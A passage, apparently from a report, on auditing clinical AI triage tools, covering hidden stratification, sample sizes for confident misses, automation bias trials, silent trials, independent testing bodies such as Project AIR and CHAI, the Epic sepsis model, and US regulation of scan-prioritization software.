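|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | – |

The classifier had apparently learned to use the chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax. Its overall AUROC of 0.87 matched the published figure for this kind of model, but that was mostly due to its performance on patients who already had treatment. It did worst on untreated patients, the ones a triage tool is meant to find.

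Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A single label covers several subtypes that aren't labelled separately, and the model may do much worse on one of them. An average hides the problem because each subtype counts only in proportion to its size.

The paper's figures on hip fractures show the same effect in a much more accurate model. The model's sensitivity was 98.1% on 643 fractures, so it missed about 12. On the 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone, its sensitivity was 91.1%, so it missed about seven. About 13% of the fractures therefore accounted for more than half of the misses.

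The researchers compared three ways to find such subtypes:

- **Labelling subtypes in advance.** Clinicians list the subtypes that matter and label them in the test set. This takes a lot of time and can't reveal a subtype that nobody thought of.
- **Examining the errors.** Clinicians look for patterns in the wrong answers, which is how the radiologist found the chest drains. A very rare subtype may not appear among the errors at all, and the clinicians may overlook a pattern that is there.
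- **Clustering.** Software groups the cases by the model's internal features and compares error rates between groups. Among the pneumothoraces, 17% of the high-error group had a drain and 84% of the low-error group did. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, clustering did not separate the known subtypes.

An auditor can use all three, starting with labels for the subtypes that clinicians already know to be dangerous. Device records and patient data alone are not enough because, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically important failures don't always follow the recorded data most readily available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that clustering can miss failures caused by how the image was taken, because training teaches networks to ignore that kind of variation. The panel should therefore write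 down what it sees in each misread image, such as blur, rotation, a tube or a cropped edge.

Published studies seldom report errors in this much detail. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of screening mammography, found seven studies with a total of 447,676 examinations. Five reported errors as false negatives or false positives. Only one reported location errors, in which the software marks the wrong place, and only one reported technical errors. If a tool flags a scan that shows cancer because of the wrong spot, the sensitivity figure still counts the result as correct, so the auditor should also check the marked location.

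### How many urgent cases a clean result needs

An audit may find no confident misses at all, but this doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the tool confidently misses a share p of urgent patients, the probability of seeing no misses among n independent urgent patients is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

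If the tool misses none of 300 urgent patients, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. Finding 300 urgent patients takes about 6,000 consecutive patients if 5% are urgent, and 30,000 if 1% are. The earlier requirements of 59 and 598 error-free cases come from the same calculation, applied to the tool's answers instead of to urgent patients.

Every miss the auditor finds increases the sample needed for the same conclusion:

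| Confident misses found | Upper limit with 300 urgent patients | Urgent patients needed for a limit of 1% | Consecutive patients at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 | about 6,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 | about 9,500 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 | about 12,600 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 | about 15,500 |

A tool can be well within the limit and still fail the audit. If its true rate of confident misses is 0.5%, a sample of 300 urgent patients has only a 22% chance of containing none. The auditor should set the sample size and the permitted number of misses in advance. Adding patients until the tool passes gives it repeated chances to pass by luck, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

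At the 99.5% threshold, the invented tool cleared 12 of 500 urgent patients. This gives an upper limit of about 3.9% for the share of urgent patients it clears, far above 1%.

By the same arithmetic, rereading a small sample proves little. If clinicians reread 300 of the 8,000 scans cleared at 99% and find no further emergencies, the rate of overlooked emergencies could still be 1%, or about 80 patients, which is more than the 30 the hospital knows about.

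### What enriched samples distort

Collecting consecutive patients is impractical for rare subtypes. Free air appeared on 10 of the 10,000 invented X-rays, so finding 300 such cases this way would take about 300,000 X-rays. The auditor has to search the archives for them instead. A sample with a higher share of urgent cases than the hospital normally sees is called enriched.

Enriching a test sample with cancer cases produces enough errors to study. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a reader study, included 220 patients, 85 of them with cancer. That is about 40 times the 9.7 per 1,000 that *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* found in the GEMINI study of routine screening in Scotland. The AI software missed 8 of the 95 cancers in the reader study. Seven of the eight were masses, and their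 average size was 10.4 mm, compared with 15.7 mm for all the cancers. Eight misses are too few to estimate a reliable miss rate, but they suggest testing the software on more small masses.

An enriched sample can't show how often errors happen in practice, because enrichment changes the predictive values, the calibration and the selective risk. It also raises the average miss rate if it over-represents a difficult subtype. Suppose the auditor collects 100 free-air X-rays and 200 other urgent ones from the archives, and the tool wrongly clears 50 of the free-air X-rays and 10 of the others. The raw miss rate is 60 out of 300, or 20%. In the example hospital, free air makes up only 2% of urgent cases, so the expected miss rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.9%.

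This correction works only if the archive cases resemble the ones the tool will be used on. A search for "free air" in old reports finds the cases that a radiologist recognized, which are probably the easier ones, so the true miss rate may be higher than the rate measured in the sample.

Invented cases can distort results in a different way. Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, tested GPT-5.2 on 1,000 cases based on emergency records, with 200 from each level of the Emergency Severity Index. Adding a written conversation between nurse and patient reduced under-triage of the most urgent patients by 91.9%. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations from a prompt that included the correct level and described how patients at that level behave. A level 1 patient, for example, might be unconscious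 while the nurse asks about breathing. The conversations may therefore have contained clues to the correct level that a real patient would not provide.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

A confident error does less harm if the nurse or radiologist notices it. Experiments in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice suggest that clinicians often miss such errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other information contradicts it.

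In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

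| Radiologists' experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment compared readings with right and wrong suggestions but included none without a suggestion, so some of the drop may reflect how much the right suggestions helped, not just the harm from the wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from 2026, adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the experiment didn't affect any real patients.

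*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study with a similar result that is closer to a confident miss in triage, because the software gave no warning where it should have. Ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The study was small and contained unusually many errors, but it suggests that readers treat the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

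Clinicians also follow wrong advice in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting in 10%.

In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing users the system's confidence. This may help when the system is unsure, but it would make a confident error more persuasive. It would also help little with a tool like ChatGPT Health, whose stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

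### Trials with language models

Randomized trials have since tested whether doctors notice errors written by a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, first released in August 2025, reports one such trial, by Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. Its suggestions were free of errors for half of the physicians and contained serious mistakes in three of the six cases for the other half.

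Graders who did not know which group each physician belonged to rated the reasoning of the group with the mistakes significantly lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the model. Since some physicians never saw the wrong advice, the difference between the groups probably understates its effect on those who did. The course did not prevent automation bias, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course reduced that bias.

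A second trial, reported in the 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a safeguard. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the advice contained serious errors in three cases. As the safeguard, one group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

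The rating was the average from three language models of different families, so it did not depend on ChatGPT's own confidence. This kind of check can expose a confident error if the checking models don't make the same mistake. But the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which helped.

Other trials measured what advice does when nobody plants errors in it, and the benefit varied widely:

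- In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of the top diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without, among 68 students.
- In a trial of 50 physicians described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to diagnostic reasoning scores (76% against 74%), even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.
- In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a list of possible diagnoses improved physicians' accuracy on radiology cases by 2.5 points, with a confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.0.

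The second result suggests that physicians can also fail to use correct advice, so an audit should count both kinds of mistake. The third matters for triage tools that hand over deferred cases with a list of possible conditions, because such a list may not help much.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found less reason for concern in real consultations. The researchers trained software to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, and it did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

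### Why nurses can still do better with AI support

Results from a working emergency department look more favourable. Taylor and colleagues studied a triage tool that shows nurses a recommendation while they assess patients. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) reports that nurses using the tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and that patients moved through the department faster. The tool is not a large language model, according to the news article *What if AI ran ER triage?*, so the result may not carry over to a generative VLM. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of this type of software, lists the company Danaher Diagnostics as an affiliation for three of Taylor's co-authors.

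The improvement is compatible with strong automation bias, because what matters for the average is how often the advice is wrong. Suppose nurses recognize 80% of urgent patients without a tool. With one, they recognize 90% of those whom the tool rates correctly and 40% of those whom it rates wrongly. If e is the share of urgent patients whom the tool rates wrongly, the nurses recognize

(1 − e) × 90% + e × 40%.

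| Urgent patients the tool rates wrongly | Urgent patients the nurses recognize |
|---|---|
| 6% | 87% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 65% |

In this invented example, the tool helps on average if it is wrong about fewer than 20% of urgent patients. In the experiments with planted errors, 30% to 50% of cases contained one, and at those rates the same behaviour does harm.

Some patients would still be worse off, even though the average improves. Of 500 urgent patients, the tool with a 6% error rate would misjudge 30. Nurses would recognize 24 of those 30 without a tool, but only 12 with it. With the tool, they would recognize 47 more of the other 470, so the department would do better overall, but 12 patients whom a nurse would have caught would now wait. If most of those 12 have the same condition, the hospital has introduced a new danger for people with that condition.

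Large screening trials also show that AI support can help at realistic error rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read with or without AI support. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Like the Taylor study, the trial measures the overall effect, so a hospital still needs to examine what its staff do when the tool is confidently wrong.

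### A silent trial followed by a reader study

A silent trial runs the tool on live cases while hiding its output from the staff who treat the patients. It measures e in the formula above at the hospital's own prevalence and on its own machines. An abstract in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) describes an eight-month silent trial at South Birmingham's breast screening service. Software called MIA read each mammogram alongside the usual two human readers. Staff then reviewed the cases where the software and the readers disagreed, and recorded the type of abnormality, the woman's age, her breast density and the machine's maker. An auditor needs the same information to look for clusters.

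Live data also reveal faults that a stored test set can't. In the GEMINI study, an old coding error that ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity kept the images of 4,992 women, or 29.1%, from reaching the software. The software also rejected 10.4% of the examinations it received because they met its exclusion criteria. A hospital that looked only at the completed readings would overestimate how many patients the tool covers.

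The silent period is the best time to collect confident errors. Once staff see the tool's output, it may influence their reports, and a radiologist who follows a wrong "not urgent" leaves no disagreement for the auditor to find. At 100 chest X-rays a day, collecting the 6,000 patients needed for a limit of 1% would take about two months. During this time, someone outside the treating team should check the hidden output and alert staff if the tool finds an emergency they missed. The auditor has to record these alerts because they change what happens to the patient.

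A silent trial can't show how staff react to the tool. For that, the auditor takes cases from it and runs a reader study:

1. The auditor selects all the confident errors and a random sample of the cases that the tool got right.
2. Each nurse or radiologist assesses every case twice, several weeks apart, once with the tool's output and once without. The order is random.
3. The screen looks exactly as it will in use. For a tool that reorders a worklist, the readers work through a queue, and the auditor records how long each urgent scan waits.
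4. The auditor reports the results separately for the tool's right and wrong answers, then combines them using the error rate from the silent trial.

The reader study has to contain more errors than daily work, and the fourth step keeps this from exaggerating the harm. Readers may also become suspicious if the tool is wrong too often. Keeping errors to one case in ten would require 300 cases to include the 30 misses, or 600 readings per person, which would take ten hours at a minute each. The auditor can reduce this load by giving each reader only some of the cases. If twelve readers each assess all 30 misses, they produce 360 readings with the tool, but the margin of error has to reflect that there are only 30 patients and 12 readers.

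If readers do much worse with the tool than without it on cases where it is confidently wrong, the hospital can change the display or stop the tool from clearing that kind of case, then repeat the study. After launch, the hospital can track how often staff overrule the tool, although *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that this number is hard to interpret. A very low rate may mean that staff follow the tool blindly or that the tool is almost always right.

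The readings without the tool give the hospital a baseline for its staff's skill. In four Polish endoscopy centres, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI support to 22.4% in the three months after. Seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain part of that fall. A hospital that repeats the unaided readings after a year, on new cases of similar difficulty, can check whether its staff have become worse at finding the emergencies that the tool misses.

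## Who should run the audit

In an independent audit, a body with no stake in the result designs, runs and reports the test, using data the developer has not seen. Hospitals seldom have one to consult. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* cites a review that found no scientific evidence of performance for two-thirds of the AI products with a CE mark, which a medical product needs for sale in the EU. Where evidence exists, it often comes from the developer, as with Aidoc's test of its own abdominal CT tool. Aidoc's figures may well be right, but a buyer can't tell how much they depend on the company's choices about the test.

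### What independence requires

Whoever picks the cases can leave out the difficult ones, so the auditor should take consecutive patients or a random sample and report every exclusion. Even a reasonable exclusion can remove many cases. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed this advice and reported that it removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only 42% of all sepsis cases there.

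The auditor should also hold the test scans, because a vendor that has seen them can train on them. Project AIR, a European initiative that compares commercial radiology products, has vendors submit their software in containers (sealed packages that run on someone else's computers). It keeps its main test set confidential so that it can reuse the scans. If a product runs only on the vendor's servers, the auditor has to send the scans there and needs new ones to test the next version.

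The auditor settles the threshold, the software version and the definition of a correct answer before the test. The vendor can advise on all three because it knows how the product is meant to work.

The auditor also needs the right to publish any result. The vendor may correct factual errors in a draft but not block publication. As calculated earlier, a tool that confidently misses 0.5% of urgent patients has a 22% chance of a clean result when tested on 300 of them. If the vendor commissions five such tests and can suppress the bad ones, it has about a 72% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. A public register that lists each test before it starts would show which tests went unpublished.

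Payment is the hardest condition to meet. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*, some members of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of hospitals and technology companies, feared that a vendor who pays for a test will expect approval, and will add the cost to its price anyway. If hospitals pay, the quality of the test depends on their budgets. One compromise is for every vendor to pay the same fee in advance into a common fund, and for someone else to choose the auditor. The vendors would still pass on the cost, but no auditor would lose a customer by reporting a bad result.

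### Epic's sepsis model

The first version of Epic's model is the best-known case of an outside test contradicting a developer's results. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's own studies at three sites found AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. An external validation at the University of Michigan in 2021 found much worse performance, as did several later studies elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three outside studies and reports an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

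Wong and colleagues say one possible cause is that the model uses antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on the order can look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Epic's own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the outside results broadly agreed. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all adjusted the model locally. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

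| Health system | AUROC, new version | Score at which it catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37 on the 0-to-100 scale, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, so a hospital still needs to check its own threshold even after a good outside test. The results may also slightly overstate the new version's performance. Staff could see its alerts and may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics because of them, and the researchers used those orders to define sepsis. However, recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch.

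Publishing bad results does not remove a product from use. In August 2025, four years after the first critical validation, more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the original model.

### Comparisons of commercial imaging products

Project AIR invited the makers of 17 eligible products to take part in a comparison, published in Radiology in 2024, and nine products were tested. According to Project AIR's *commercial AI for bone age prediction on hand XR*, seven of them looked for lung nodules on chest X-rays from 386 patients. Four had a higher AUROC (0.86 to 0.93) than 17 human readers, who averaged 0.81 on a subset of the X-rays. The other three did not differ detectably from the readers. The two products that estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray were about as accurate as people. Diagnostic Imaging's *Four out of seven AI algorithms offer better lung nodule detection* notes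 that the study gave no clinical information and tested the products alone, although most are meant to assist a radiologist.

A newer comparison gave less reassuring results. Researchers in Sheffield ran seven commercial products on chest X-rays from 5,235 patients, 72 of whom had a confirmed lung cancer visible on the image. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* (May 2026) reports that the least sensitive product found 15 of the 72 cancers (20.8%) and the most sensitive found 56 (77.8%). Three products found more cancers than the radiologists had in their original reports, and four found fewer. The number of additional false positives ranged from 10 to 2,039.

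All seven AI chest X-ray products in the comparison had a CE mark (Hall, 2026, *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*), so the mark would not have helped a hospital choose between them. The X-rays came from one centre and one radiography system, so the ranking might differ elsewhere.

The Sheffield study also shows why the auditor has to define a correct answer beforehand. One product outlined the right area on an X-ray with a classic sign of cancer but labelled it as a collapsed part of the lung. A vendor would want to count that as a hit, but for triage it should count only if the label would have moved the patient up the queue.

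Some products do well under independent testing. In a study of diabetic eye screening in London, eight commercial systems analysed 1.2 million retinal photographs from more than 200,000 visits. The researchers ran the systems in a secure computing environment and compared the results with gradings by up to three people. pharmaphorum's *Platform tests commercial algorithms for NHS use for bias* reports that all eight passed. The study's paper in The Lancet Digital Health, *Automated retinal image analysis systems*, says such systems could replace the first round of human grading.

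They were not a random selection, though. The researchers invited 25 companies and only eight accepted, according to AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025). A company that expects a poor result has good reason to decline. In a comparison of four retinal systems in Tanzania, several developers also refused or did not reply, according to ICEH's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. A buyer should therefore ask vendors which independent comparisons they have turned down.

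### A claim of one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patient records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In other words, it claimed that its software almost never produced seriously wrong or misleading text. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company over what his office called false and misleading statements (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

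The agreement itself describes the claims more cautiously, as "likely inaccurate" statements that "may have violated" state consumer law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reports, and the company paid no financial settlement. But it must disclose known risks in its marketing and explain what its figures mean and how it calculates them, according to Mondaq's *Generative AI healthcare company settles with Texas AG*.

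The case therefore doesn't show the true error rate, but a buyer could have asked how many outputs had been checked. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence requires checking about 300,000 independent outputs and finding no severe errors. If a vendor claims such a rate, the hospital should ask who checked that many notes.

### What published evaluations leave out

Published research does not fill the gap for vision-language models (VLMs). The literature search in *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) found 34 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and March 2026 that tested medical VLMs on more than task accuracy.

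| What the study evaluated | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, for example to altered images or wording | 14 | 41.2% |
| Hallucination | 9 | 26.5% |
| Distribution shift | 6 | 17.6% |
| Visual grounding (whether answers rest on the image) | 5 | 14.7% |
| Interpretability | 4 | 11.8% |
| Fairness | 4 | 11.8% |
| Calibration and uncertainty | 2 | 5.9% |
| Safety | 2 | 5.9% |

Only five studies in the review included a check such as removing or swapping the image. Checks like these would be rarer still among all evaluations of medical vision-language models, because the review excluded those that reported only accuracy. It also tracked 29 preprints separately, so its counts miss some of the newest work. Sadanandan and colleagues propose an eight-item minimum checklist for authors, reviewers and regulators.

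Even simple independent tests of VLMs can be useful. Researchers at Kobe University tested six models on 247 chest X-rays without any special training or prompting, and sensitivity for lung nodules ranged from under 1% to 27%, according to AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*. The study was small and used only one collection of X-rays, but a vendor whose product builds on such a model should have to show how much its own training improved the model.

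Older types of imaging software have a different gap, a shortage of prospective studies and data on patient outcomes. Hall (2026) reports in *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening* that a review of 16 CE-marked products for CT lung cancer screening found that only 6.7% of the supporting studies were prospective and none measured what happened to patients.

### The candidates

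**The hospital** has the patients, scanners and staff, so a silent trial or a reader study can't take place without it. But few hospitals have the people to compare several products before they buy one. A hospital that has already announced a purchase, or helped to develop the tool, also has a stake in the result. Shawn Griffin, who heads the US accreditation body URAC, makes this point about both hospitals and vendors in Periop Leader (2025), though URAC sells accreditation, so it has a stake too.

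**University groups** ran most of the comparisons described above. They know the methods and have good reasons to publish, but they can't force vendors to take part. They are also often slow. The Sheffield X-rays date from 2020 and 2021, and the results came out in May 2026. Epic's second model had been on sale for more than three years before the four-system study appeared. Universities can have commercial ties too, as in the triage study by Taylor and colleagues.

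**A national laboratory** could keep permanent staff and a sealed collection of scans, and a government could make participation a condition of sale. The nearest US example is a pilot that the National Institutes of Health ran with MITRE, which operates a federally funded health research centre. The pilot dealt with AI in research and produced a survey of existing resources and some practical trials, but no verdicts on clinical products. A national collection would miss the peculiarities of individual hospitals, and a change of government could end the laboratory's funding.

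**A professional registry** collects results from many hospitals over time. The American College of Radiology runs one, Assess-AI, for imaging tools already in use. A registry can reveal that a tool works worse on one make of scanner, which a single hospital might never notice. But it comes too late for an audit before clinical use. If it uses radiologists' reports as the reference standard, the weaknesses of those reports described earlier also affect its results.

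In December 2023, CHAI proposed assurance laboratories in the medical journal JAMA as a "shared resource" for testing AI to common standards, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands*. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* describes a network of certified, independent laboratories.

Critics doubted the independence of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). Its backers include Microsoft, which sells AI, and large health systems such as Mayo Clinic and Duke Health, which could end up judging products that compete with those of fellow members. Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* reports that Republican members of Congress warned of a significant conflict of interest and singled out laboratories that charge fees. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, called CHAI a potential "cartel"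 that could pressure startups into joining, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that the coalition brings people together to develop best practices and is not a regulator.

CHAI had certified two laboratories, but at the end of 2025 Fierce Healthcare reported that the plan for a nationwide network was no longer being pursued. Two programmes now do part of this work, but neither would replace the audit. URAC's accreditation covers how an organization manages its AI, including contracts and data, but not the code of the individual tool. The Consumer Technology Association's standard for predictive health AI covers recalibration and testing before deployment, but companies declare their own compliance and the standard excludes generative AI.

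None of these bodies can run the whole audit. The most workable division is for an outside body to run the sealed test of calibration, abstention and shift, and for the hospital to run the silent trial and reader study to a protocol that the outside body has fixed and can inspect.

### The case against a mandatory audit

The first drawback is the clinicians' time an audit takes. A limit of 1% on confident misses requires 6,000 consecutive patients, 300 of them urgent. If two clinicians each spend three minutes per patient, the labelling alone takes 600 hours. A large vendor can absorb that more easily than a startup, so a mandatory audit could leave hospitals with fewer products to choose from.

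Delay can also harm patients. In the invented example from the previous section, nurses recognize 80% of urgent patients without a tool and 87% with a tool that misclassifies 6% of them. During a silent trial with 300 urgent patients, the department would miss 21 more of them than it would with the tool switched on.

If the tool in the same example were instead wrong about 30% of urgent patients, nurses using it would recognize only 75% of urgent patients. Switching it on immediately would lead them to miss 15 more over the same period, and the extra misses would continue until someone noticed. The hospital doesn't know which of the two tools it has until it runs a trial, and the delay from the trial is limited.

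Small hospitals may be unable to run the test. If 5% of chest X-rays show an urgent case, a hospital that takes 20 a day sees about one urgent case a day and would need about ten months to collect 300. It may also lack a statistician. If the rule applied to every hospital separately, the hospitals with the fewest radiologists would get triage tools last, even though they may need them most.

### How often people get triage wrong

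The remaining objection is that nobody audits human triage this strictly. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) studied 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 emergency departments in California run by the health system Kaiser Permanente. They estimated that nurses assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, under-triaging 3.3% and over-triaging 28.9%.

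The researchers judged each level by what happened to the patient afterwards. A level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if, for example, staff had to put them on a ventilator. A level 2 or 3 patient counted as over-triaged if staff used fewer than two types of resource, such as laboratory tests and X-rays. Eight clinicians reviewed 200 records and agreed with this automatic judgement in 96% of cases.

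The standard is harsh because it assumes the nurse could have known exactly what each patient would need. If we count only the larger discrepancies, which Sax and colleagues call meaningful, under-triage falls to 1.1% of visits and over-triage to 7.0%. But like accuracy, the low under-triage rate is misleading because few patients are critically ill. Nurses identified only 66% of those who were.

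### Shared audits, scaled to the risk

Hospitals could share most of the work. If 20 of them each contributed 300 consecutive patients to one regional audit, they would reach the 6,000 together, and the labelling would take 30 hours per hospital instead of 600. A startup would also face one test instead of 20. The London eye study shows that a screening programme's routine images can be used to test many products at once.

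The shared result would still be an average across hospitals, and Epic's thresholds show how much hospitals can differ. Each hospital would contribute only about 15 urgent patients, so even if the tool missed none of them, its true miss rate there could be as high as 18%. Each hospital would still need to check its own threshold, run a silent trial of a few weeks to catch technical faults and gross failures, and keep labelling a random sample after launch.

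The size of the audit can also depend on what the tool is able to do to a patient:

| What the tool does | What limits the harm | Reasonable audit |
|---|---|---|
| Flags scans and leaves the rest in order | A radiologist reads every scan in turn | Shared test and a short silent trial |
| Suggests a level to a triage nurse | The nurse sees the patient and can overrule it | The same, plus a reader study |
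| Moves scans to the back of the queue | Very little until someone reaches the scan | All of these, plus a certified local threshold and a review of every confident error |
| Advises people at home | Nothing, if the user follows the advice | Shared tests before release, including full conversations |

A tool in the first row could go live after weeks, which answers much of the objection about delay. The vendor would need to return for the larger audit before letting the same software clear scans.

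Human error is a reason to test current practice in the same way. The auditor can compare nurses' decisions with and without the tool, using the same patients and the same definition of urgency. A tool that identified 80% of critically ill patients would fail a requirement of 95%, but it might still be an improvement in a department where nurses identify 66%. The comparison should be made separately for each condition, as in the tests of the tool. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* breaks down triage accuracy this way for nurses at Kaiser Permanente, covering a type of brain haemorrhage, torn aortas and a severe form of heart attack.

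The audit should also compare results across patient groups. In the data from Sax and colleagues, nurses under-triaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of those by non-Hispanic white patients, before any adjustment for other differences. A tool trained on past triage levels could learn that gap, while one trained on patient outcomes might narrow it.

Even at equal error rates, software's errors can be more dangerous than nurses' errors. Nurses differ in what they overlook, so a colleague may notice what one of them misses, but software that tends to miss free air under the diaphragm will do so on every shift and in every hospital that uses the same version. Human under-triage rates also differed threefold between the 21 departments, so a tool that would help the weakest department could make the best one worse.

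## What regulators require now

The main rules for triage tools in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require evidence that a tool performs as intended, but none mentions abstention or the calibration of confidence scores. Statutes and regulations bind the manufacturer, while guidance describes what a regulator would like to see and allows other ways to comply. Drafts and recommendations have no legal force until someone adopts them.

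### The US rule for scan triage software

The FDA has a separate regulation for software that prioritizes scans, 21 CFR 892.2080, which places it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Class II is for devices that need more than the general rules for all devices, but that the FDA understands well enough to write "special controls" for (Federal Register, 2025). Special controls are binding requirements for one type of device. The manufacturer normally also submits a premarket notification (a 510(k)) and waits for the FDA to clear the product.

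The regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, covers software that notifies clinicians of time-sensitive images. The software may not remove cases from the reading queue, and ordinary reading must remain "the default option for all cases". The hypothetical tool from earlier sections, which moves scans to the back of the queue, would probably not meet this definition, so its maker would need another route to market. The regulation also doesn't cover tools that sort patients from text alone.

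The special controls require the manufacturer to provide:

- results of stand-alone tests, with protocols and data sets specified in advance
- evidence of "effective triage", such as a shorter time until clinicians review the prioritized images
- enough cases from important groups, for example different scanners or associated diseases, to estimate performance in each
- a hazard analysis
- labelling that reports diagnostic accuracy with confidence intervals and warns of conditions under which the device "may fail" or perform worse than expected.

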